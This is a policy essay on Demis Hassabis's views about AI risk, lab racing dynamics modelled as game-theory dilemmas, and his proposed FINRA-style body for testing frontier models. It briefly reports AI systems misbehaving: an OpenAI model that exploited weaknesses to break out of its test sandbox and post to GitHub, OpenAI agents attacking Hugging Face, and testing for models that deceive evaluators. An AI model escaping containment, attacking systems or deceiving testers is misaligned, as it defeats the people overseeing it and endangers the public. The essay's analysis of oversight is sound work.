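The Stanford Daily reported that Hassabis asked supporters of open-source AI how they planned to deal with the "bad actor problem". Most of this concern applies to open-weight models, whose parameters people can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, ban users, and fix or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the parameters, they can run the model without the company's filters, train it to stop refusing, and keep using it after a safer version is released.

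Controls on closed models are imperfect too. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they had tried. But the time they needed to find a general method had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. These stronger safeguards do not restrain someone who has a capable model at home.

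How much closed models protect the world therefore depends on how far open models lag behind them. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

In July, Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that today's AI-driven cyber risks were "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, those abilities and much graver biological and nuclear threats could be in open models that no government controlled. He is very likely right about the cyber risks, because with a lag of four to seven months, open models should match July's closed models by early 2027, about a year before his deadline. For open models to pose the graver threats by then, closed models would have to become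 that dangerous by about the middle of 2027. That part of his warning is more a forecast about the frontier labs than about openness, and he stressed that the labs' own future models would be risky too.

At Stanford he had presented the same short delay as good news for young people in India, who could now use tools they would once have had to go to Silicon Valley for. Wider access is also much of the case for open models. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can study how the model works without asking permission. A country with no frontier lab can adapt one to its own languages. Hassabis also says he wants to avoid a few companies controlling a technology that everyone needs, and open models make such control harder.

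Supporters of openness also argue that critics should focus on marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed this approach. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view that year, concluding that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and recommending that the government monitor them.

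Marginal risk is the right measure, but it can change. An open model adds almost no risk if a closed model will answer the same dangerous question after a few rephrasings. It adds more as closed models' safeguards improve, which is what AISI's testers found. Hassabis does not seem to oppose openness in general. He gave away AlphaFold's structures, and Google has released open-weight models called Gemma since 2024. His worry makes most sense for models near the frontier, where a few months' delay may be the only time defenders have to prepare.

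### Whether there is time to prepare

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, AISI judged that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that some risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. If the forecast Hassabis gave at Stanford is right, the institutions using those practices have only a few years before AGI.

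People have given this kind of warning too early before. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that now seems very weak, fearing that people would use it to produce propaganda and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Stronger models could still be dangerous, but the episode shows that even a model's makers can badly misjudge how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

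Kapoor and his co-authors expect institutions to take years to change. Slow adoption allows more time to deal with some problems, such as sudden unemployment, but not with crime, because an extortionist can start using a new model the day it comes out.

Preparation can also speed up once people see a threat. AISI made its main security changes within about two months of reporting its incident. In 2020, drug companies took eleven months to get from the coronavirus's published genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine, far faster than for any earlier vaccine, though more than a million people had died by then. So the time available depends partly on whether the first serious accident is small enough to serve as a warning.

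### How small risks add up

A risk that seems tolerable for one year can become large over ten. If *p* is the chance of an irreversible disaster in any one year, and it stays the same, the chance of at least one such disaster in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of disaster is 2% each year, the chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.98^10, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of disaster, slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with one die.

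| Yearly chance at the start | Over ten years, if it stays the same | Over ten years, if it halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 4% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% |

The last column shows how much the total risk depends on whether people learn to reduce it. If they halve the risk every year, most of the danger comes in the first two or three years, and the total levels off at about 4% for a starting risk of 2%. Hassabis's description of the next few years as "very critical" makes most sense if he expects a dangerous period that people can get through, rather than a risk that never falls.

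The 2% is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires because thousands of houses burn every year, but AI has caused no irreversible disasters to count. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly risk was below 2%, people would need about 148 years without such a disaster. That calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every year, but the models of 2026 are very different from those of 2023.

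Decades without a disaster prove little about how low the risk was. Two hostile powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without a nuclear war. That is some evidence, though not decisive, that the risk has been below 2% a year, because even with a 2% risk every year, the world would have had about a one-in-five chance of avoiding nuclear war this long.

Asking experts doesn't solve the problem either. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. But when they asked other researchers about the same outcome happening specifically because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%, even though one cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, called for better tools to measure the safety of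 advanced AI. Such tools could show how often a model deceives its testers or how easily people bypass its safeguards, but someone would still have to guess how often such failures would lead to a catastrophe.

### Cautious optimism and room to recover

In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it too. Three years later Hassabis told the Stanford students that he was a "cautious optimist" and was "very optimistic that we're going to get this right".

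The two positions are compatible. The statement gave no probability, and someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of a good outcome can reasonably want governments to work on the other 10%. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, Hassabis declined to put a number on the risk but thought it was more than negligible. His optimism is also conditional. He wrote in July that people could deal with the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that they were not doing so.

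The main opposing view is that Hassabis should look for safety in resilience rather than prevention. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished between anticipation, which tries to prevent a particular danger, and resilience, the ability to recover from dangers nobody foresaw. He thought anticipation worked well only when people knew what was coming. Otherwise they would spend money on the wrong threats and miss the lessons of small failures. Hassabis says there is "huge uncertainty" about AI and that the experts disagree, which by Wildavsky's reasoning favours resilience. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

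Resilience would widen the margin for error without anyone having to predict what a model will do. Good backups limit the damage from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI agent launched it. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective masks would help against both an engineered disease and ordinary flu. If measures like these made half of all otherwise irreversible disasters recoverable, a 2% yearly risk of irreversible disaster would fall to 1%, and the ten-year risk would fall from 18% to just under 10%.

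But trial and error only works if people survive the errors, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 when writing about extinction. Resilience works well against hacking, partly against pandemics and poorly against AI systems that people can no longer control, so the room for error depends on which of these dangers is real. In his July essay, Hassabis writes a lot about testing models before release and almost nothing about helping hospitals or water companies recover if the tests miss something.

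## Why does he think AI companies cannot slow down on their own?

Hassabis thinks that an AI company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage. According to McDowell's transcript, he told Levin that the labs are in a "prisoners' dilemma", because making a model safer takes longer than releasing it and seeing what happens, so "a defector has some advantage". Each company then cuts safety because the others might. The argument is sound if the companies each act alone and think the danger is small, but weaker if they think the danger is large and can check on their rivals. By late 2026, the heads of the biggest labs were saying that the danger was large.

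He described two races, one between the companies, which he called "pretty life or death for them", and one between the United States and China. The second makes the first harder to stop, because an American company willing to accept a truce with its American rivals might still worry about Chinese ones.

Hassabis also said that the heads of the labs discuss safety together and that "everybody wants that". At Davos, Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline for AGI to his own, according to dig.watch. But people in a prisoner's dilemma can all want the same outcome and still fail to reach it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

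The argument assumes that safety work takes extra time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Spending a month testing a finished model does delay its release, but some safety work also improves the product, such as preventing an agent from deleting users' files. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top" that works against the race to the bottom. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that recruits and customers can see and that don't slow development much. Amodei also admits that it works better for the leading company, which gives a careful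 lab another reason to stay ahead.

### Two labs

Suppose two labs each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If they go at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each lab that rushes also adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would subtract *L* from what each lab gets.

Rushing raises a lab's payoff by 3 whatever its rival does, from 5 to 8 if the rival is careful and from 2 to 5 if the rival rushes. It also brings an expected loss of *pL*. Both labs therefore rush whenever *pL* is below 3, though both would be better off if they were careful. If each lab loses 20 in a disaster, they rush whenever *p* is below 0.15.

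At *p* = 0.1, two careful labs get 5 each, while two rushing labs face a 20% chance of disaster and get only 1 each on average. Yet neither rushing lab can do better by slowing down alone, because it would then get 0.

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and the labs disagree about it. A lab that puts it at 5% will move faster than one that puts it at 20%, so the least worried lab sets the pace, and it may also be the most wrong. If each of five labs independently had a one-in-five chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about two in three.

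The labs' losses also don't include most of the harm a disaster could do to everyone else. A company can't lose more than it has, but the public could lose far more than any company is worth. Suppose a disaster would lose the public 1,000. At *p* = 0.01, a lab that rushes gains 3 and has an expected loss from disaster of only 0.2, while the public's expected loss is 10.

Now suppose the first lab to rush creates all the risk and a second adds none. That is roughly true of a model that gives criminals a dangerous new ability, since one such model is enough. If *pL* is above 3, a lab with a careful rival should be careful too, because it would lose more than it gained by rushing. But a lab whose rival is already rushing should join in, because the danger exists anyway and it can at least win back 3. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and it has two stable outcomes, one where both labs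 are careful and one where both rush.

| | Each rusher adds a 10% risk | Each rusher adds a 20% risk | The first rusher creates a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| One rushes | 6 for the rusher, 0 for the other | 4 for the rusher, −2 for the other | 4 for the rusher, −2 for the other |
| Both rush | 1 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| What is stable | Both rush | Both careful | Either |

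In the trust dilemma, a lab that fears disaster must also expect its rival to hold back before it will do so itself. If it puts the probability that its rival will be careful at *q*, it should be careful when *q* is greater than 3/(*pL*). It therefore has to be 75% sure of its rival when *pL* is 4, as in the last column, but only 25% sure when *pL* is 12. Inspectors who could see what each lab was training would raise *q*, so trust and verification can be enough. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would also need penalties, because a lab does best by rushing even when it is certain its rival will be careful.

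The example assumes that rushing only moves money from one lab to the other, but speed may benefit both. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always unsafe earn 68 if they avoid disaster, against 59 for two who are always safe. Safety is better for the pair only if the unsafe players' total risk of ruin is above about 13%. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drives unsafe development. This bears on Hassabis's worry about companies fighting for their lives, since a lab that has fallen behind may be the most likely to cut corners.

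### More labs and hidden progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which runs from 0, if they don't care who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

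Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By cutting safety slightly, a team becomes more likely to win but also more likely to ruin its own victory. The two effects balance at a safety level of:

μ / (*en*)

Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If the result is above 1, the teams are completely safe. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

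Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams at full enmity, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other, but Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, holding back when they get too far ahead of safety. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, as in the trust dilemma. Secrecy makes pacing harder,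 because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices.

This is a better guide to real labs, which release models every few months and watch each other closely. It also suggests how large the danger must be for firms to prefer pacing. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. Pacing would give them 5% growth, so both would prefer it to endless racing only if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 5% a year. Even then, one firm might gain by speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier.

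Researchers disagree in the same way about states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country prefers being ahead to being safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a trust dilemma, because an uncontrolled AI would also threaten the country that built it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that either description can be right, depending on how much states fear losing control. The danger is greatest when two rivals are nearly level, because each then has the most to gain from speeding up.

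### AGI in a research facility

Hassabis would have preferred a CERN-like facility to the race. Scientists there would have criticised one another's ideas and understood each step before taking the next. He told Levin that AGI might have arrived ten years later this way, and told Abram that it might have taken "a decade or even two decades longer". Specialised systems like AlphaFold would have supplied cures in the meantime.

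Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, under a convention that bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Its largest particle collider took 14 years from approval to first beam. CERN could take that long because no company was hoping to profit from discovering the Higgs boson. A CERN for AI would have needed every serious competitor to join, or some way to stop those that didn't, because an outside group could have used its published results to go faster. Hassabis hasn't explained how he would have arranged either.

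He says chatbots ended the plan because they turned a scientific problem into a commercial one. He had expected a machine to need experience of the world, through a robot's body or a simulation, before it could handle language well, but transformers learned language from text on the internet. He called this probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. He attributes it to human testers, who pass on a little of their own experience of the world when they approve or reject a model's answers. Once models could handle language well, companies could improve a product people wanted by spending more on chips and engineers.

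OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hassabis told Abram that researchers had been so aware of such systems' flaws that they didn't realise how many people would find uses for them. Google had invented the transformer and built its own chatbot, but had not released it to the general public. It opened its chatbot Bard to users four months after ChatGPT appeared.

AlphaFold is good evidence that the slower path would still have brought large benefits, because DeepMind solved the protein-folding problem in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The commercial race may even have slowed such work by drawing scientists and chips into chatbots. But the slower path might also have missed some benefits, because few problems suit a specialised system as well as protein folding. As Levin pointed out, it came with data and a clear objective, and many diseases come with neither. General models have also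 solved mathematical problems for which nobody had built a specialised system.

Delaying AGI could lead to many deaths even if specialised systems provided most of the benefit. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose AGI would prevent a quarter of those deaths and specialised systems only 15%. A ten-year delay would then mean about 10 million more deaths. The delay might still be worthwhile. More than 8 billion people are alive, so if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about an eighth of a percentage point, it would on average save more lives than it lost. The case for the CERN path therefore depends on how much safer it would have been, and Hassabis makes that case sound easier than it is by treating the delay as nearly harmless.

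He also gave Abram some reasons to think the race had made AI safer. Millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss, and the public has been able to get used to AI gradually. A research facility would have needed other ways to find those faults and prepare the public.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. This is a better argument against a pause in 2023 than against a CERN-style project, whose scientists would have kept building stronger models to study. If he is right, though, most of the extra time should be saved for the end, and Hassabis told Abram that he wanted the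 care taken in "the latter stages".

### What the companies did in 2025 and 2026

By the time Levin asked whether the labs should still regulate themselves, they had mostly kept the promises that barely slowed them down and loosened the ones that might have forced them to stop.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership in their announcement of the change. That same month Hassabis told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe. In March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the model card that normally reports safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international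 summit in Seoul. Google, which had labelled the early release experimental, said it was keeping those commitments. The Financial Times reported that spring that DeepMind, unlike CERN, was also delaying some research papers by six months to keep them from competitors.

The labs' safety policies increasingly depended on what other labs did. Google said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't ensure adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. These companies reasoned as if they were in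 the trust dilemma, where one lab's restraint achieves little once another has created the danger.

AI companies have also shown some restraint. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed them. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and offered it to selected organisations that could fix them. That cost revenue, but holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow development, because the company can still use the model to help build the next one.

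Amodei changed his mind and called for slower development on 12 September 2026, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through, and he did not commit Google to anything specific. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

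Amodei did commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. At the end of November he added that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait could get longer, and the company has also delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

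Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day waiting period. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to become extremely dangerous, he argues, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. Amodei had called the rule an experiment and "a first small step". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down.

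The prisoner's dilemma fits the start of the race better. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Google was holding back, and since hardly anyone expected a chatbot to cause a catastrophe, moving first looked like an easy gain. The trust dilemma fits late 2026 better, if the companies' leaders believe what they have said about the danger. A leader who fears losing the internet to a swarm of agents within a year has good reason to be careful if rivals are careful too.

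The leaders have no way to know whether their rivals are slowing down. A company might offer fourteen days because it is afraid of being the only one to slow down, or because it wants credit for slowing down without doing so. Evaluators inside every lab could help show which. If they confirmed that a company's rivals had slowed and the company raced ahead anyway, Hassabis's bleaker description would be the right one.

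### Hassabis's own part in the race

Hassabis helped start the race he deplores. After Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that if somebody was going to build powerful AI, it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. In 2021, a group who had left OpenAI, partly over how it handled safety, founded Anthropic. Each new lab treated the race as unavoidable and sped it up by joining.

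Hassabis told Abram that an engineer has to be practical and "make the best of" the world as it is, even if a scientist would have chosen a different one. He told Levin that Google was an important actor but only one of several. If the others would carry on regardless and the danger would be the same, he would achieve nothing by leaving the race and would lose his influence over how it is run. His argument is weaker if each lab adds its own risk, because one fewer racer would then make the world somewhat safer. Both conditions probably hold to some extent, because one careless lab is enough to spread a dangerous ability, and every lab that trains powerful agents can also have its own accident.

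That is a reasonable defence of staying in the race, but it doesn't excuse a late model card, which Google could have published on time without losing its place. Google could also promise to hold back its next model for a set period if OpenAI and Anthropic did the same, and it would lose nothing if they refused. Hassabis came closest to this in July, when he suggested that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown, but he didn't say how dangerous things would have to become first or how long Google would be willing to wait.

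## What regulation did he ask for, and what came of it?

Hassabis asked for a standards body that the AI industry would pay for and the US government would oversee. It would test the most capable models before release and could eventually keep them off the American market. He wanted it running by the end of 2026, but as of early December it did not appear to exist. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a version without government oversight, and six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. No federal law yet required a model to pass a safety test.

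### From Stanford to July

At Stanford, Hassabis described the qualities he wanted in regulation but didn't propose a specific design. According to McDowell's transcript, he wanted "some form of government involvement" and rules that are "dynamic", though he admitted people don't usually associate that word with regulation. He said a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly address the wrong thing by now. He also thought the leading scientists would not agree on a short list of checks, because the science isn't settled. He wanted the labs to inform the rules, since they see new problems first.

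The Stanford Daily reported one concrete proposal from Hassabis, periodic independent evaluations of what models can do. These would work alongside existing rules for AI in driving, medicine and other fields. A medical regulator can judge whether a diagnostic system reads scans accurately, but it has no reason to check whether the general model behind that system could help someone attack a power station. Hassabis expanded on the evaluations in his July plan but left out the rules for specific fields.

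In June the US government stepped in without a system in place. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, as Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Export controls normally keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers, so they were an unusual way to decide whether a model was safe. According to Axios, the order also froze Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it to the public in July after testing with the Commerce Department.

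Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". The episode probably made the labs more willing to accept regulation, because a company can plan for a known review period but not for a sudden order. By then he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, so he may already have been circulating a version of the plan when he told Levin he had "some ideas".

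In April, Thomas had proposed something similar to the central idea of Hassabis's July essay, and in June Google published a framework with the same structure. Hassabis published the essay under his own name, but he was arguing for something close to his employer's policy.

### The standards body he proposed

Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He wanted independent experts to hold most of its board seats. He told Axios they should include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

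Industry would provide most of the money, because expert testers are expensive and large-scale tests use a lot of computing power. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year before running any tests. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much, which is a practical reason to put the testers in a private body.

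To see how the process would work, imagine that a company plans to release a model called Heron on 1 June.

1. Heron scores above the thresholds on the body's benchmarks, so it counts as "Frontier-class" and its maker as a "Frontier Lab". If it had scored lower, as most models from startups and universities would, the company could have released it without review.
2. In early May the company gives the body access to Heron. Testers check whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories join in where national security is at stake.
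3. The testers then give Heron long tasks to carry out as an agent, and look for deception or attempts to bypass its safeguards. They also check that people can read its reasoning and that the images it makes carry a digital watermark.
4. Suppose Heron deceives the testers. While the scheme is voluntary, the company can presumably release it anyway. Once the scheme is mandatory, the company can't offer Heron in the United States until it passes.
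5. After the release, a user discovers a way to make Heron write working attack code. The company works with the body to fix the problem.
6. About every three months, the body replaces tests that have become outdated or too easy. Heron's successor eventually faces held-out tests, which the labs have not seen and so can't train a model to pass.

Hassabis also wanted frontier labs to vet key staff, protect themselves against hackers, pay for safety research and publish model cards, something Google had been late to do for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside auditors would help with the assessments.

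Hassabis wrote that labs would share models "up to 30 days before release", which makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that handed over Heron two days before launch would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported the period as at least 30 days, which would be a better rule but isn't what Hassabis wrote.

A larger problem is that the review depends on a planned release, while a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. Kahn describes a powerful model that OpenAI was testing internally in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The model was supposed to stay inside the sandbox but had conflicting instructions about where to post its results. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox so that it could post its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A review a month before release could easily have come too late to prevent that. Thomas would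 also require tests for models that companies use only internally.

The same gap weakens the most ambitious part of the plan, the power to coordinate a slowdown in development. A body that examines only finished models could delay their release, but it couldn't tell whether the labs had slowed their training. To check that, it would need inspectors inside the companies, which Hassabis didn't propose.

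### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for the American public generally has to join FINRA. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees fund it. FINRA writes rules for its members, licenses their brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It can fine, suspend or expel a member that breaks the rules, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public.

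The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. Most of FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can add to or delete from them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA is a reasonable model for a technical industry that changes faster than government officials can follow. The people who write its rules know the business, and the government can overrule them. Thomas points out that Congress has also used supervised private regulators for futures trading, electric grid reliability and horse racing.

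But FINRA mostly polices how firms behave. It doesn't generally test an investment before a broker can sell it, whereas Hassabis's body would test each frontier model before the public could use it. In that respect, his body would be more like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. FINRA can also order a broker to repay customers it cheated, but repayment couldn't undo the release of a dangerous pathogen.

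The number of members matters too. Losing any one of its small members would barely affect FINRA's budget. If five labs split the cost of an AI body equally, each would pay 20% of the body's budget, so a lab's threat to leave would be serious while membership was voluntary. Thomas would instead charge companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. This would make the body less dependent on any single lab.

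An AI regulator would also need more secrecy than FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that FINRA's examiners have never uncovered anything that mattered to national security on its own. An AI body with early access to every frontier model would soon hold many such findings, which would make it a target for foreign spies.

FINRA's process may also be too slow for Hassabis, who wants new tests about every 90 days. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule change. Thomas adds that American constitutional law doesn't let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. The government might be able to get around this by approving the procedure for choosing tests, so that testers could replace individual tests without asking again.

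### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later if it proves dangerous.

Once Hassabis's scheme became mandatory, it would have much the same effect as Amodei's, since both could keep Heron off the American market. But under Amodei's plan, a public official would be responsible for the decision instead of Hassabis's body, and the labs couldn't threaten to withdraw their funding. Hassabis's body, however, could pay its testers more and change its tests more quickly.

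Hassabis's version may be more politically independent than a government agency, even though it relies on the industry's money. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, as Thomas notes, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. Government bodies can also be unstable. Chris Fall, director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already dropped its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn.

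The FAA's history also shows that a government agency can depend too much on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stricter system. Government agencies would sort AI into hazard levels, with tighter safeguards required at each higher level, much as health officials set biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon staff do in weapons factories. Those examiners could have seen OpenAI's model break out of its sandbox, so this proposal deals with accidents during development better than Hassabis's or Amodei's.

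### Reactions and objections

Most of the industry welcomed Hassabis's plan. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. Even David Sacks, who generally opposes regulation of technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. This support made the plan easier to adopt, but it also suggested that the companies did not expect it to burden them much. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap".

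The most serious objection is that the body would come to serve the labs instead of the public. FINRA's record gives critics some evidence. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on cases against brokers, so it isn't neutral, but even a much shorter list would make FINRA look lenient. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules.

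An AI lab could make the same calculation. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty up to then. If a month's delay would cost a lab $500 million in sales, the lab would lose less by paying a $70 million fine, even if the fine were certain. Losing access to the American market would be a far stronger threat, so it matters a great deal when the voluntary scheme becomes mandatory. Hassabis wrote only that this could happen "quickly" once the tests had proved "effective and robust", and he did not say who would judge that. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear timetable for ending it and independent audits.

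Hassabis's main protection against capture is a majority of independent board members. FINRA has one too, with 12 public members to 10 from industry, but critics still accuse it of favouring large firms. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and bar the industry from funding the writing of standards, though labs could pay for shared testing equipment. Thomas would let the government write a rule itself if the body refused to, and he expects rival labs to want one another inspected. These protections are sensible, but none would produce expert testers who have never worked for a lab.

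Smaller companies worry about a different kind of capture, in which the largest labs write rules that keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused those labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses his complaint. But if the large labs influence the benchmarks, they can help decide which of their rivals must go through the review. For this reason, Thomas would give that decision to the government.

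Benchmarks could also miss dangerous models. A small system built for biology might score badly on general tests and still help someone design a toxin. Thomas would start with a simpler test, covering any developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 calculations, and later replace it with a measure of ability. That threshold already looks too high, and Hassabis was right to base his definition on what models can do. In December, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer calculations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

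The tests will sometimes be wrong. Suppose labs submit 30 frontier models a year, three of them are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of dangerous models. The body would then miss about one every three years. If labs trained their models to do well on the tests and the tests caught only 50%, it would miss three every two years. Held-out tests, which labs don't see in advance, are therefore one of the most valuable parts of the plan. Hassabis would introduce them only once the body had the skill to write its own.

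The objection that review would delay releases is weaker. A lab can keep working on Heron's successor while the body tests Heron, so a 30-day review would delay each model by a month without slowing the rate of progress. Labs also test their own models before release, and the two sets of tests could run at the same time. If a model failed and the lab had to retrain it, the delay would be longer but also most useful.

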